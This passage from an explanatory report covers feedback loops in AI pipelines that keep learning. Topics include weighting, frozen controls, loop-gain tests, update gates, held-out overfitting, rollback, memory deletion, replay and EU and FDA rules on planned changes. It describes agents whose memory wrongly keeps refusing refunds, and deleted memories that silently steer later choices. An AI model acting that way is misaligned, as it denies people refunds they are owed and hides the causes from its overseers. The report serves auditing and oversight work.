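In this example, dividing each reply's successes by the number of times it appeared gives the same answer. Weighting becomes necessary when the probability varies from case to case. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) cites a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Surgery succeeded for 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure for 83%, but surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat. In the study, patients with small stones had a 24% chance of surgery and patients with large stones 77%. Weighting by these chances puts surgery at 83% and the other procedure at 78%.

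That correction assumes that stone size was the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in Bing's advertising data, and they warn that factors nobody recorded could reverse the result again. A pipeline can avoid this problem by making some of its choices at random and logging each choice with the probabilities it used, because the model may have changed by the time anyone wants to reconstruct them.

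The price is a noisier estimate. If a reply has a true success rate $r$ and the same probability $p$ in all $N$ cases, the variance of its weighted rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{r}{p} - r^2\right).$$

In the example, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point for A and 4.4 for B. If the pipeline had shown each reply 500 times, B's standard error would have been 1.9 points. If it had shown B in only 1% of cases, B's standard error would have been 14 points, and each success would have added ten points to B's rate. There is no estimate for a reply that the pipeline never shows.

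Choosing replies at random in a small share of cases gives every acceptable reply some minimum probability of being used. Suppose the pipeline chooses between A and B with equal probability in 4% of its cases. With 10,000 cases a week, about 200 guests get the reply that the pipeline rates lower. If that reply does succeed 10 percentage points less often, random selection causes about 20 more failures a week, but its results can also show when the pipeline's rating is wrong.

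Comparing replies on a random slice of cases does not show whether months of updates have helped. To measure that, the operator can have a frozen version serve another slice, using the weights, prompt, memory and search index it had on the day of the freeze. If success rates rise by five points for both versions, the customers or the season probably changed. If only the live version's rate rises, the updates probably caused it. If the frozen version serves 500 cases a month and succeeds in about 80% of them, its monthly success rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so small effects take many months to detect.

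The guests in the frozen slice also miss any real improvements, and the two groups may affect each other. Bottou and colleagues point out that an ad system can easily split its users into groups, but not its advertisers, because several advertisers compete in each auction. A frozen slice is a sound recommendation for agentic pipelines, but it is untested as a safeguard.

### Measuring loop gain with a known change

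To measure loop gain, an operator can add a small known change to the pipeline's output and see how much of it comes back. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) developed this method for prediction systems. In one example, a search engine predicts which results are "newsy", partly from how often people click on them. If it features the results with high predictions, people click on them more, which raises the next predictions. Switching the predictor off would reveal this effect, but in a large system it may be unclear what the rest of the software should do without the predictions.

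Suppose a support pipeline scores the articles in its knowledge base for usefulness and ranks higher-scoring articles higher in search results. The operator adds 2 points to the scores of a random half of the articles and subtracts 2 from the rest, so the halves differ by 4 points on average. If the pipeline's newly calculated scores a week later differ by 2 points on average, feedback has reproduced half of the original difference, and the loop gain is 0.5. Because the operator picked the halves at random, only feedback or chance can explain the difference in the new scores.

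More generally, the operator adds random noise $\nu$ to each published score and then fits a line that predicts the next score from that noise. The slope is the gain:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{next score},\ \nu)}{\text{Var}(\nu)}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{n}},$$

where $s$ is the natural spread of the next scores, $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise and $n$ is the number of scores. If $s$ is 20 points, $\sigma$ is 2 and $n$ is 10,000, the standard error is 0.1. That is enough to distinguish a gain of 0.5 from 1, but not 0.9 from 1.1. Doubling the noise has the same effect on precision as quadrupling the number of scores, but it also makes the search results worse. A less disruptive improvement is to predict each article's next score from its current one first, which removes much of the natural spread.

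Wager and colleagues tested the method on records from a classifier in a working search engine. They added artificial feedback to about 50,000 historical cases, using rules chosen to violate the method's assumptions. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, including a jump at the point where the classifier's decision changes. The researchers knew the true feedback only because they had added it themselves, and the test was not run on a live system.

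The main advantage of adding noise is that the operator doesn't need to know the route the feedback takes. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a model that uses the price of ad clicks to judge whether a search is commercial. Another team starts using the model to fetch more ads for the searches it rates highly. More ads compete, click prices rise, and the model becomes more confident that those searches are commercial. The model's builders may not know that the other team uses it, but noise added to its output would still show up in the click prices it relies on.

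Chamandy and colleagues also simulated a year of weekly predictions with a gain of 0.3, using the estimated gain to subtract the echo from each new prediction. When the noise was a tenth as large as the natural random variation, the corrected predictions were at first about as bad as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. Noise 0.7 times as large as the natural variation worked well, but noise 1.3 times as large spoiled the early predictions without making the later ones much more stable. Removing feedback may therefore require more noise than detecting it.

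A gain test can miss feedback that takes longer than one cycle to return or that passes from one article to another. A test that uses a small change also measures the gain only near the current state, which is misleading for loops like the squaring example in the first section.

Operators could adapt the idea to an agent's memory by inserting a harmless, distinctive phrase into 100 stored records instead of adding a number. They would then count how many new records contain the phrase after one cycle. A count of 50 would suggest a gain of about 0.5. This adaptation is untested, and a phrase may spread more or less easily than a mistaken rule.

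### Update gates and the noise they let through

An update gate admits a change only if it passes a test. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop with such a gate for about nine weeks. Language-model agents proposed 4,545 changes to the settings of cvc5, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. In the final version of the loop, a test program that the agents could not edit ran each proposal on a fixed set of problems and normally kept a change only if the new settings solved more problems with verified answers.

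The gate rejected every proposal that made cvc5 give wrong answers, of which there were 6,661. On problems that the tuning had not used, the final settings solved 7.8% more than the official settings in the 2026 benchmarks and 6.8% more in the 2025 benchmarks, averaged over 13 categories.

However, most changes in the last phase were probably accepted because of noise. Of 57 accepted changes, 31 improved the count by one problem, while repeated runs with identical settings in one category differed by up to four. Only one change passed a statistical test, and none did after Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

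Comparing each candidate with a past record makes this worse. In one category, the record was 3,396 problems, the highest of ten runs of equivalent settings. Those runs averaged 3,386, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a candidate that is truly five problems better would beat the record only about one time in six. A candidate that is no better would beat it about one time in 40, so a long search will admit some useless changes while rejecting most small improvements. Running the current version alongside each candidate would make the comparison fair but double the amount of testing.

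### How repeated use draws a held-out set into the loop

Scores from a held-out set can also influence later candidates. For example, suppose a developer submits 100 sets of random answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and learns only the total score for each set. He keeps the sets that scored above 50, reverses the answers in those that scored below 50, and takes a majority vote on each question. The combined answers get about 79 questions right, though the method is no better than chance on new questions. With 1,000 sets, he would get about 99 right. An agent that bases each proposal on the scores of its earlier ones can overfit the held-out set in a similar way, even if it never sees the questions.

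*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a remedy called Thresholdout. A program compares each candidate's average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they differ too much, the candidate has overfitted, and the program returns a score with carefully chosen random noise added.

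Such confirmations reveal very little. If the answers so far total $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible histories of answers. If a candidate chosen without any answers would get a misleading test result with probability $\beta$, a candidate chosen using the answers gets one with probability at most $2^k\beta$. A thousand unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow $2^{1000}$ histories, which makes the bound useless. But if at most two of the thousand answers are "overfitted", there are only about 500,000 possible histories.

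The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out examples, $n$, as long as the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than $n^2$. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) criticizes this limit on overfitted candidates. The guarantee also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging population, which may not be true of a support pipeline's customers. Dwork and colleagues illustrated the method only with a simple experiment on synthetic data. An operator should therefore replace the held-out set from time to time, even when using Thresholdout.

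For agents, even a fresh held-out set may be too small to trust. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let an agent improve its written instructions for reproducing software vulnerabilities, where a single task can take 30 minutes. They used 40 held-out tasks to choose among successive versions of the instructions. The chosen version scored 62.5% on those tasks but only 51% on 80 others. Testing every version on the 80 tasks cost $1,400 in total.

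Their alternative uses no held-out set. At every step, a language model classifies each proposed improvement as either filling a gap in the instructions or already covered by them. The optimisation stops when the share that fills a gap stays close to 7.3% for three checks in a row. This rule selected an earlier version, which scored 55%.

The advantage over the held-out set is three tasks out of 80, which could easily be chance. Ullah and colleagues also derived the 7.3% from held-out scores in ten earlier runs, so the rule did need held-out data once. But their objection to small sets is sound, because a score on 40 tasks has a standard error of about eight points. Distinguishing 51% from 55% would take around 1,200 tasks per version, which would cost about $2,400 at roughly $2 a task.

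Generating more candidate answers doesn't make up for a weak test for choosing among them. *Designing Agentic AI Workflow Portfolios under Imperfect Selection and Compute Cost* (Abdolmaleki, Jasin and Wang, 2026) measures a selector by how much it raises the odds of picking a correct answer over picking at random. Suppose a selector multiplies those odds by four. With one correct answer among five, the random odds are 1 to 4, so the selector succeeds half the time. Adding five more wrong answers lowers the random odds to 1 to 9 and the selector's success rate to 31%.

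In one set of experiments, choosing among several workflows instead of using only the best one raised accuracy by 3.1 and 7.5 points on two customer-service datasets, but by only 0.9 points on a question-answering benchmark, where the selector was weaker. Pythia's selector, which chose among old prompts, also depended on a good score.

### Limits on the size, speed and cost of change

A gate decides which updates get through, while other limits restrict how much a pipeline can do before anyone notices a problem. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, recommend tracing feedback loops, watching for drift, throttling calls and resetting faulty components, but they test none of these measures. The evidence for the limits below is also uneven:

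| Limit | Failure it stops | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped update size | Large overcorrections | Slower repair of real errors | Ullah and colleagues tested restricted edits in single runs |
| Slower update cycles | Oscillation caused by old data | Errors stay in service longer | Tested in neural-network training, but not separately in agents |
| Step and spending caps that halt | Runaway and failure to stop | Some good long runs end early | Recommended, without a controlled comparison |
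| Automatic stop when progress ends | Endless search | Some late improvements are lost | Ullah and colleagues tested one rule |
| Rollback of weights and memory together | Persistence of a bad update | Good changes since the last copy are lost | Recommended; OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback tested only the restoring of a model |

A cap on update size limits oscillation but may not end it. If the team from the first section, which corrects by 2.1 times the gap, caps each correction at 5 points, the swings no longer grow without limit, but they continue at about 2.5 points on either side of the target. They die out only if the team corrects by a smaller multiple of the gap. A cap also does nothing to prevent drift.

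Ullah and colleagues limited updates by accepting a proposed improvement only if several of the 16 tasks in its batch supported it. With the threshold at 20% of the tasks, the agent scored 48%, the same as without the filter. The score fell to 42% at a 30% threshold and 35% at 40%, probably because too few useful changes got through. Starting from the 20% version, they allowed only small rewordings wherever the instructions already covered a problem, and the score rose to 51%.

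Correcting less often helps keep a loop stable when results arrive late. As calculated earlier, a team that corrects weekly using two-week-old results must correct by less than 62% of the gap each time to keep the loop stable. If the team waits three weeks between corrections, the results already include the effect of its last correction, and the limit rises to twice the gap. Hysteresis similarly slows switching between strategies.

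Caps on steps and spending should halt the agent instead of sending a warning. At its average rate of spending, the accounting agent from the section on deployed systems would have reached a $500 cap in under 40 seconds. The cap has to cover retries and any agents the first one starts. Each call's cost should also count toward the cap before the call starts, because otherwise 100 calls in progress at $3.30 each could add $330 after the cap was reached. A halt can leave a task half finished, with the refund paid but no message sent, so the harness should give a person a list of the completed actions.

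Without an automatic stop, a search can continue long after it has stopped being useful. In one category, the agents in the cvc5 experiment ran for 1,361 rounds and about 229 hours of measurement after their last accepted change. In the other categories, the acceptance rate late in the last phase was about 1%. At that rate, 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so a run that long would be a reasonable signal to stop. However, stopping then could miss late gains, since one change added 30 solved problems after many small acceptances.

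Rollback has to restore weights and memory from the same moment, and the saved copy should also include the prompt and search index. If an operator restores only the weights, the old model will read the bad version's records and may follow them. Restoring only the memory leaves the bad model running, and it will write similar records again. After a full rollback, the operator can add back newer facts that came from outside the pipeline, such as payment records and guests' own messages, but not the conclusions the bad version drew from them. Rollback cannot undo a refund the pipeline paid or an answer a guest acted on.

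### The support agent redesigned

Suppose the company from the first section now lets its pipeline answer guests directly, so no worker checks the replies first. A redesigned pipeline could work as follows, with illustrative numbers for 10,000 cases a week:

1. When a guest asks about a refund, a random draw sends the case to a frozen version 5% of the time and to the live version otherwise. Both read the current rulebook, which only policy staff can edit.
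2. The live version drafts two acceptable replies. The harness sends the one it ranks higher with a probability of 95% and the other with 5%. It logs that probability, the version and the records that the model read.
3. The harness halts the run after 30 tool calls or $2 of spending, including retries, and passes the case to a worker.
4. The new record stays out of the memory for 14 days. The harness then stores it only if the payment went through correctly and the guest did not come back with the same problem. A person checks a sample of refusals, because a guest who was wrongly refused may simply give up. Guests' ratings go into the log but do not decide what the pipeline stores.
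5. Once a month, the company trains a new candidate on the weighted cases and the original human-written examples. By then, the results of the previous update have arrived.
6. The candidate and the live version each answer 600 questions three times. Policy staff have answered these questions from the rulebook. The gate reports only pass or fail, and the candidate passes if its lead is larger than the differences between repeated runs. Staff replace some of the questions every quarter and whenever a rule changes.
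7. Every quarter, the operator runs a gain test on the article scores. If the gain is above 0.8, automatic updates stop until someone has found the route and weakened it.
8. The company saves the weights, prompt, memory and search index with each release. If the live version falls more than two points behind the frozen one over a month, the harness restores the last good copy of all four.

Suppose a refund rule changes, but the live version keeps refusing refunds under the old one. Refused guests may not complain, so the payment records look normal. The frozen version also learned the old rule, so it may make the same mistake, and comparing the two versions would then miss the error. The caps don't help either, since each refusal is quick and costs little. Someone who knows the current rule would have to catch the error by checking the refusals, or update the questions so that the next candidate's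 wrong answers reveal it.

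## Records, audits and legal duties for systems that keep learning

Suppose someone on the policy staff traces one of those wrong refusals to a memory entry stating that guests who cancel late never get refunds. Deleting the entry is quick, but the company also has to find the guests who got wrong answers because of it. It can do that only if the pipeline kept the right records at the time.

### What the records have to contain

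Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and which model version produced it. Lineage is the chain that connects the data to everything the pipeline later derived from it. To reconstruct a feedback loop, an auditor needs both, along with the score that decided what the loop reinforced:

| For each | The record should contain |
|---|---|
| Decision | The time, the versions of the model, prompt, tools and memory, the entries the model read, and every tool call and reply |
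| Memory entry | When the pipeline wrote it, from which run or document, what evidence supported it, and whether that evidence still holds |
| Training example | The person or model version that wrote it, the score it received, and the version of the evaluator |
| Update | The old and new versions, the test results, and who approved the change |

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends most of the details for memory entries, as well as linking each retrieval to the answers, actions and new memories that followed. According to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026), an auditor can work from the input, the tool interactions, the check that accepted the result, and the state that followed, without making the model reproduce its output exactly.

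Existing logs often lack details that auditors need. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents' logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without timestamps, an auditor may be unable to tell whether an answer came before or after an update.

The organisation of records also affects how well they can be audited. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 run records from agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acted as the auditor and had to find the exact location of requested evidence. It found all of the evidence when the files were ordered by workflow stage and linked to one another, 43.2% when the same files lacked that organisation, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the other two sets. The test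 used one system's own record format, so the perfect scores may not carry over to other logs.

### Which answers depended on the wrong entry

Suppose the logs show that the support model read an incorrect entry in 40 cases. The pipeline stored 12 of those cases as new records, and a model later condensed some of them into two rules. In another 300 cases, the support model read at least one of these records or rules. The entry could therefore have affected 340 answers, but searching the logs for the entry finds only 40.

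Deleting the entry leaves the 12 records and two rules in use, so the error can reproduce itself. It also doesn't identify the 340 guests, and if it removes the entry's links too, it destroys the evidence needed to find them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore argues that an operator's recovery has to cover everything derived from the original record, not only the record itself.

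Such descendants can make up much of a memory. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleted text can also remain in backups and unused parts of a database. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory system, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting an agent's memory record did not keep the information from coming up again in the same session. In 280 short episodes, an agent learned something, such as a home address, used it in answers, summaries or plans, and then had to forget it. After the deletion, the information still came up in 86% to 100% of episodes, depending on the benchmark, exactly as often as when the researchers did nothing.

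Searching for deleted text can miss its continued influence on an agent's choices. In another test, the agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An agent that had never seen the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time, while one that had seen it avoided the provider every time, even after the deletion, and never mentioned the objection.

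In the benchmark *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), most memory systems left their stored data unchanged when a user asked the agent to forget something, while some others deleted or refused too much. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's users can delete saved memories but must delete chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

Deleting every descendant would also go too far. If one of the two rules in the refund example summarises ten cases, nine of them may be sound. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) proposes counting the sources of each summary and deleting only those that depend entirely on the removed memory. The others need repair, and the order can matter because some repaired items cannot go back into use until the items they depend on are ready (*MEMOREPAIR*, 2026).

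An operator can prepare for this by recording what each stored conclusion is based on. In the main experiment of *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), this made an agent nearly as safe as one that checked every memory before use, with 37% fewer checks. However, it works only to the extent that the model writing each memory records the reasons for it.

The list of 340 answers has two further weaknesses. It includes answers that would have been the same without the entry, and it omits effects that the logs cannot trace. If the company used even one of the affected runs to retrain its model, the entry may have influenced any answer from the new model, and the list no longer narrows down which answers were affected.

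### What replay can establish

Replay can shorten the list by testing whether an answer changes when the incorrect entry is removed. The simplest form of replay can't run this test, because it reuses recorded replies instead of calling the model, and no reply was recorded for a prompt without that entry. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that records every reply from the model and the tools, then supplies those replies when the program makes the same requests again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds to this record the configuration and a graph of which events depended on which. Such a replay can rebuild a run exactly even though the model's output is random, so it shows what the model read and did.

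For that, the auditor has to run the model again, preferably many times. Suppose the model refuses a refund in 90% of reruns with the entry in its prompt and in 30% without it. At least

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.3}{0.9} = \frac23$$

of the refusals in such a case then depended on the entry. Replay cannot show whether one particular guest's refusal was among them. With 20 reruns of each kind, the 60-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points, so detecting small effects takes many more reruns. The auditor also needs the old model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

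Yao and colleagues combine provenance with reruns. Their method finds the step at which the unwanted information arrived, restores the agent's state from just before it, and reruns the session from that step without the information. If the information arrived at step $\tau$ of a $T$-step session, the rerun takes $T - \tau + 1$ steps. For example, if it arrived at step 31 of 40, the method reruns ten steps instead of all 40.

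The method's results matched those of a full restart on every test. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a full restart, though ordinary caching alone reduced the restart to 202. The experiment used small models, and its harness tracked every dependency perfectly, which a deployed harness may not do.

The proof that this recreates the state of an agent that never saw the information needs three conditions:

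- The model's output is deterministic, or the replay uses the same random numbers.
- Apart from the removed information, everything the agent later observed would have been the same.
- The agent has not caused any outside effects that the operator cannot undo.

The refund case fails the second condition as soon as a guest replies. A guest who had received her refund would not have written back to complain, so the rest of the recorded conversation would not have happened.

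Hidden randomness in the software can also spoil a replay. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, the simulated world of apps and people mentioned earlier. They made 284 attempts, using the recorded program code instead of asking a model for new code. When they restored only the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs passed the checks on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 passed.

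Most of the 26 additional runs differed only in what they printed, and at most a handful differed in their database changes or test results. In one case, the same request received the same response but changed the database differently, which an auditor comparing only the responses would have missed. AppWorld runs entirely on the researchers' computers, so replay is probably harder with a live payment system or search engine, which nobody can reset to an earlier state.

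Complete logs also conflict with the duty to delete personal data. *Forget the Lineage* proposes cryptographic erasure, in which the operator encrypts the data and later destroys the key, which makes the remaining copies unreadable. If the links between records survive, the company can still find the 340 answers, but it cannot rerun the cases whose text it erased.

### EU rules on feedback loops, logs and planned changes

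The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in certain products that need outside safety checks, and AI used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants is.

Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" affect the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. The article sets no limit on loop gain and prescribes no test. The outputs of loops that only run up costs or reduce variety may not count as biased, but the same paragraph requires every high-risk system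 to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

It is less clear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its weights are fixed and only its memory grows. The Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that handles refunds differently because of the cases it has stored seems to fit that description.

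Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for certain biometric systems. For other systems, it does not specify whether the logs must include memory versions or the lineage of each entry.

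Before release, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 43* page includes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

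The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of these duties. It moved the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12 and 15, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but assessors have little to check until the requirements apply.

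Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent released in November 2027 could therefore accumulate memories for years, and it is unclear whether that would ever count as such a change.

The Omnibus also lets operators of other AI systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. It specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Operators must follow strict safeguards, and the permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

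### The US change control plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for changes that a developer plans in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers medical devices with AI software. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes three parts of such a plan, which an imaginary program that finds fractures in X-rays can illustrate:

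- The planned modifications, such as retraining every quarter on images from new hospitals.
- The method for developing, testing and introducing them, such as a fixed set of images on which the new version must find at least as many fractures as the old one.
- An assessment of their effects, such as the risk that retraining makes the program worse at reading children's X-rays.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission. The agency issued the current final version on 18 August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the agency's statement that its guidance documents are not legally enforceable.

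The existence of guidance does not show that the plans work. Testing whether they do would require comparing how devices perform after updates made under a plan with how they perform after updates that the FDA reviewed separately.

### Planned changes and a memory that changes with every task

Both sets of rules work best for a named product with occasional updates that its developer can describe. An agent's memory may change after every task, and nobody can list its contents in advance. A developer could instead specify the rule for writing memories, the permitted sources, and the limits that performance must stay within. This may or may not satisfy Article 43(4), because the provider would have fixed the procedure in advance but not the individual changes.

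CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) comes closest to an answer. CERRE is a think tank, and its series on the Act had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The paper concludes that performance changes from user interactions may fall under the exception if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This conclusion gives providers a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as possible in the first assessment.

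When CERRE published its paper in June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications. The Omnibus separately requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring plans for systems in use, including a voluntary template.

In a pipeline, updating one system can also make another less reliable. In an example from CERRE, a hospital program rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second program uses the ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that follows the first program's approved plan makes it more accurate but changes what its ratings mean, so the second program may now miss patients in danger, although nobody has modified it. Assessing each program's changes separately would not reveal the problem. CERRE also considers the Act poorly suited to general-purpose agents that drift into high-risk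 work, such as comparing job applicants, although nobody deployed them for it.

A planned limit also has to be measured from the assessed version, since a limit on each update does not limit the total change. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by at most two points, and the agent's growing memory lowers it by half a point a month. Comparing each month with the previous one would never show a breach, but comparing the agent with a working copy of the assessed version, including its memory, would show one in the fifth month, when the total drop reaches 2.5 points.
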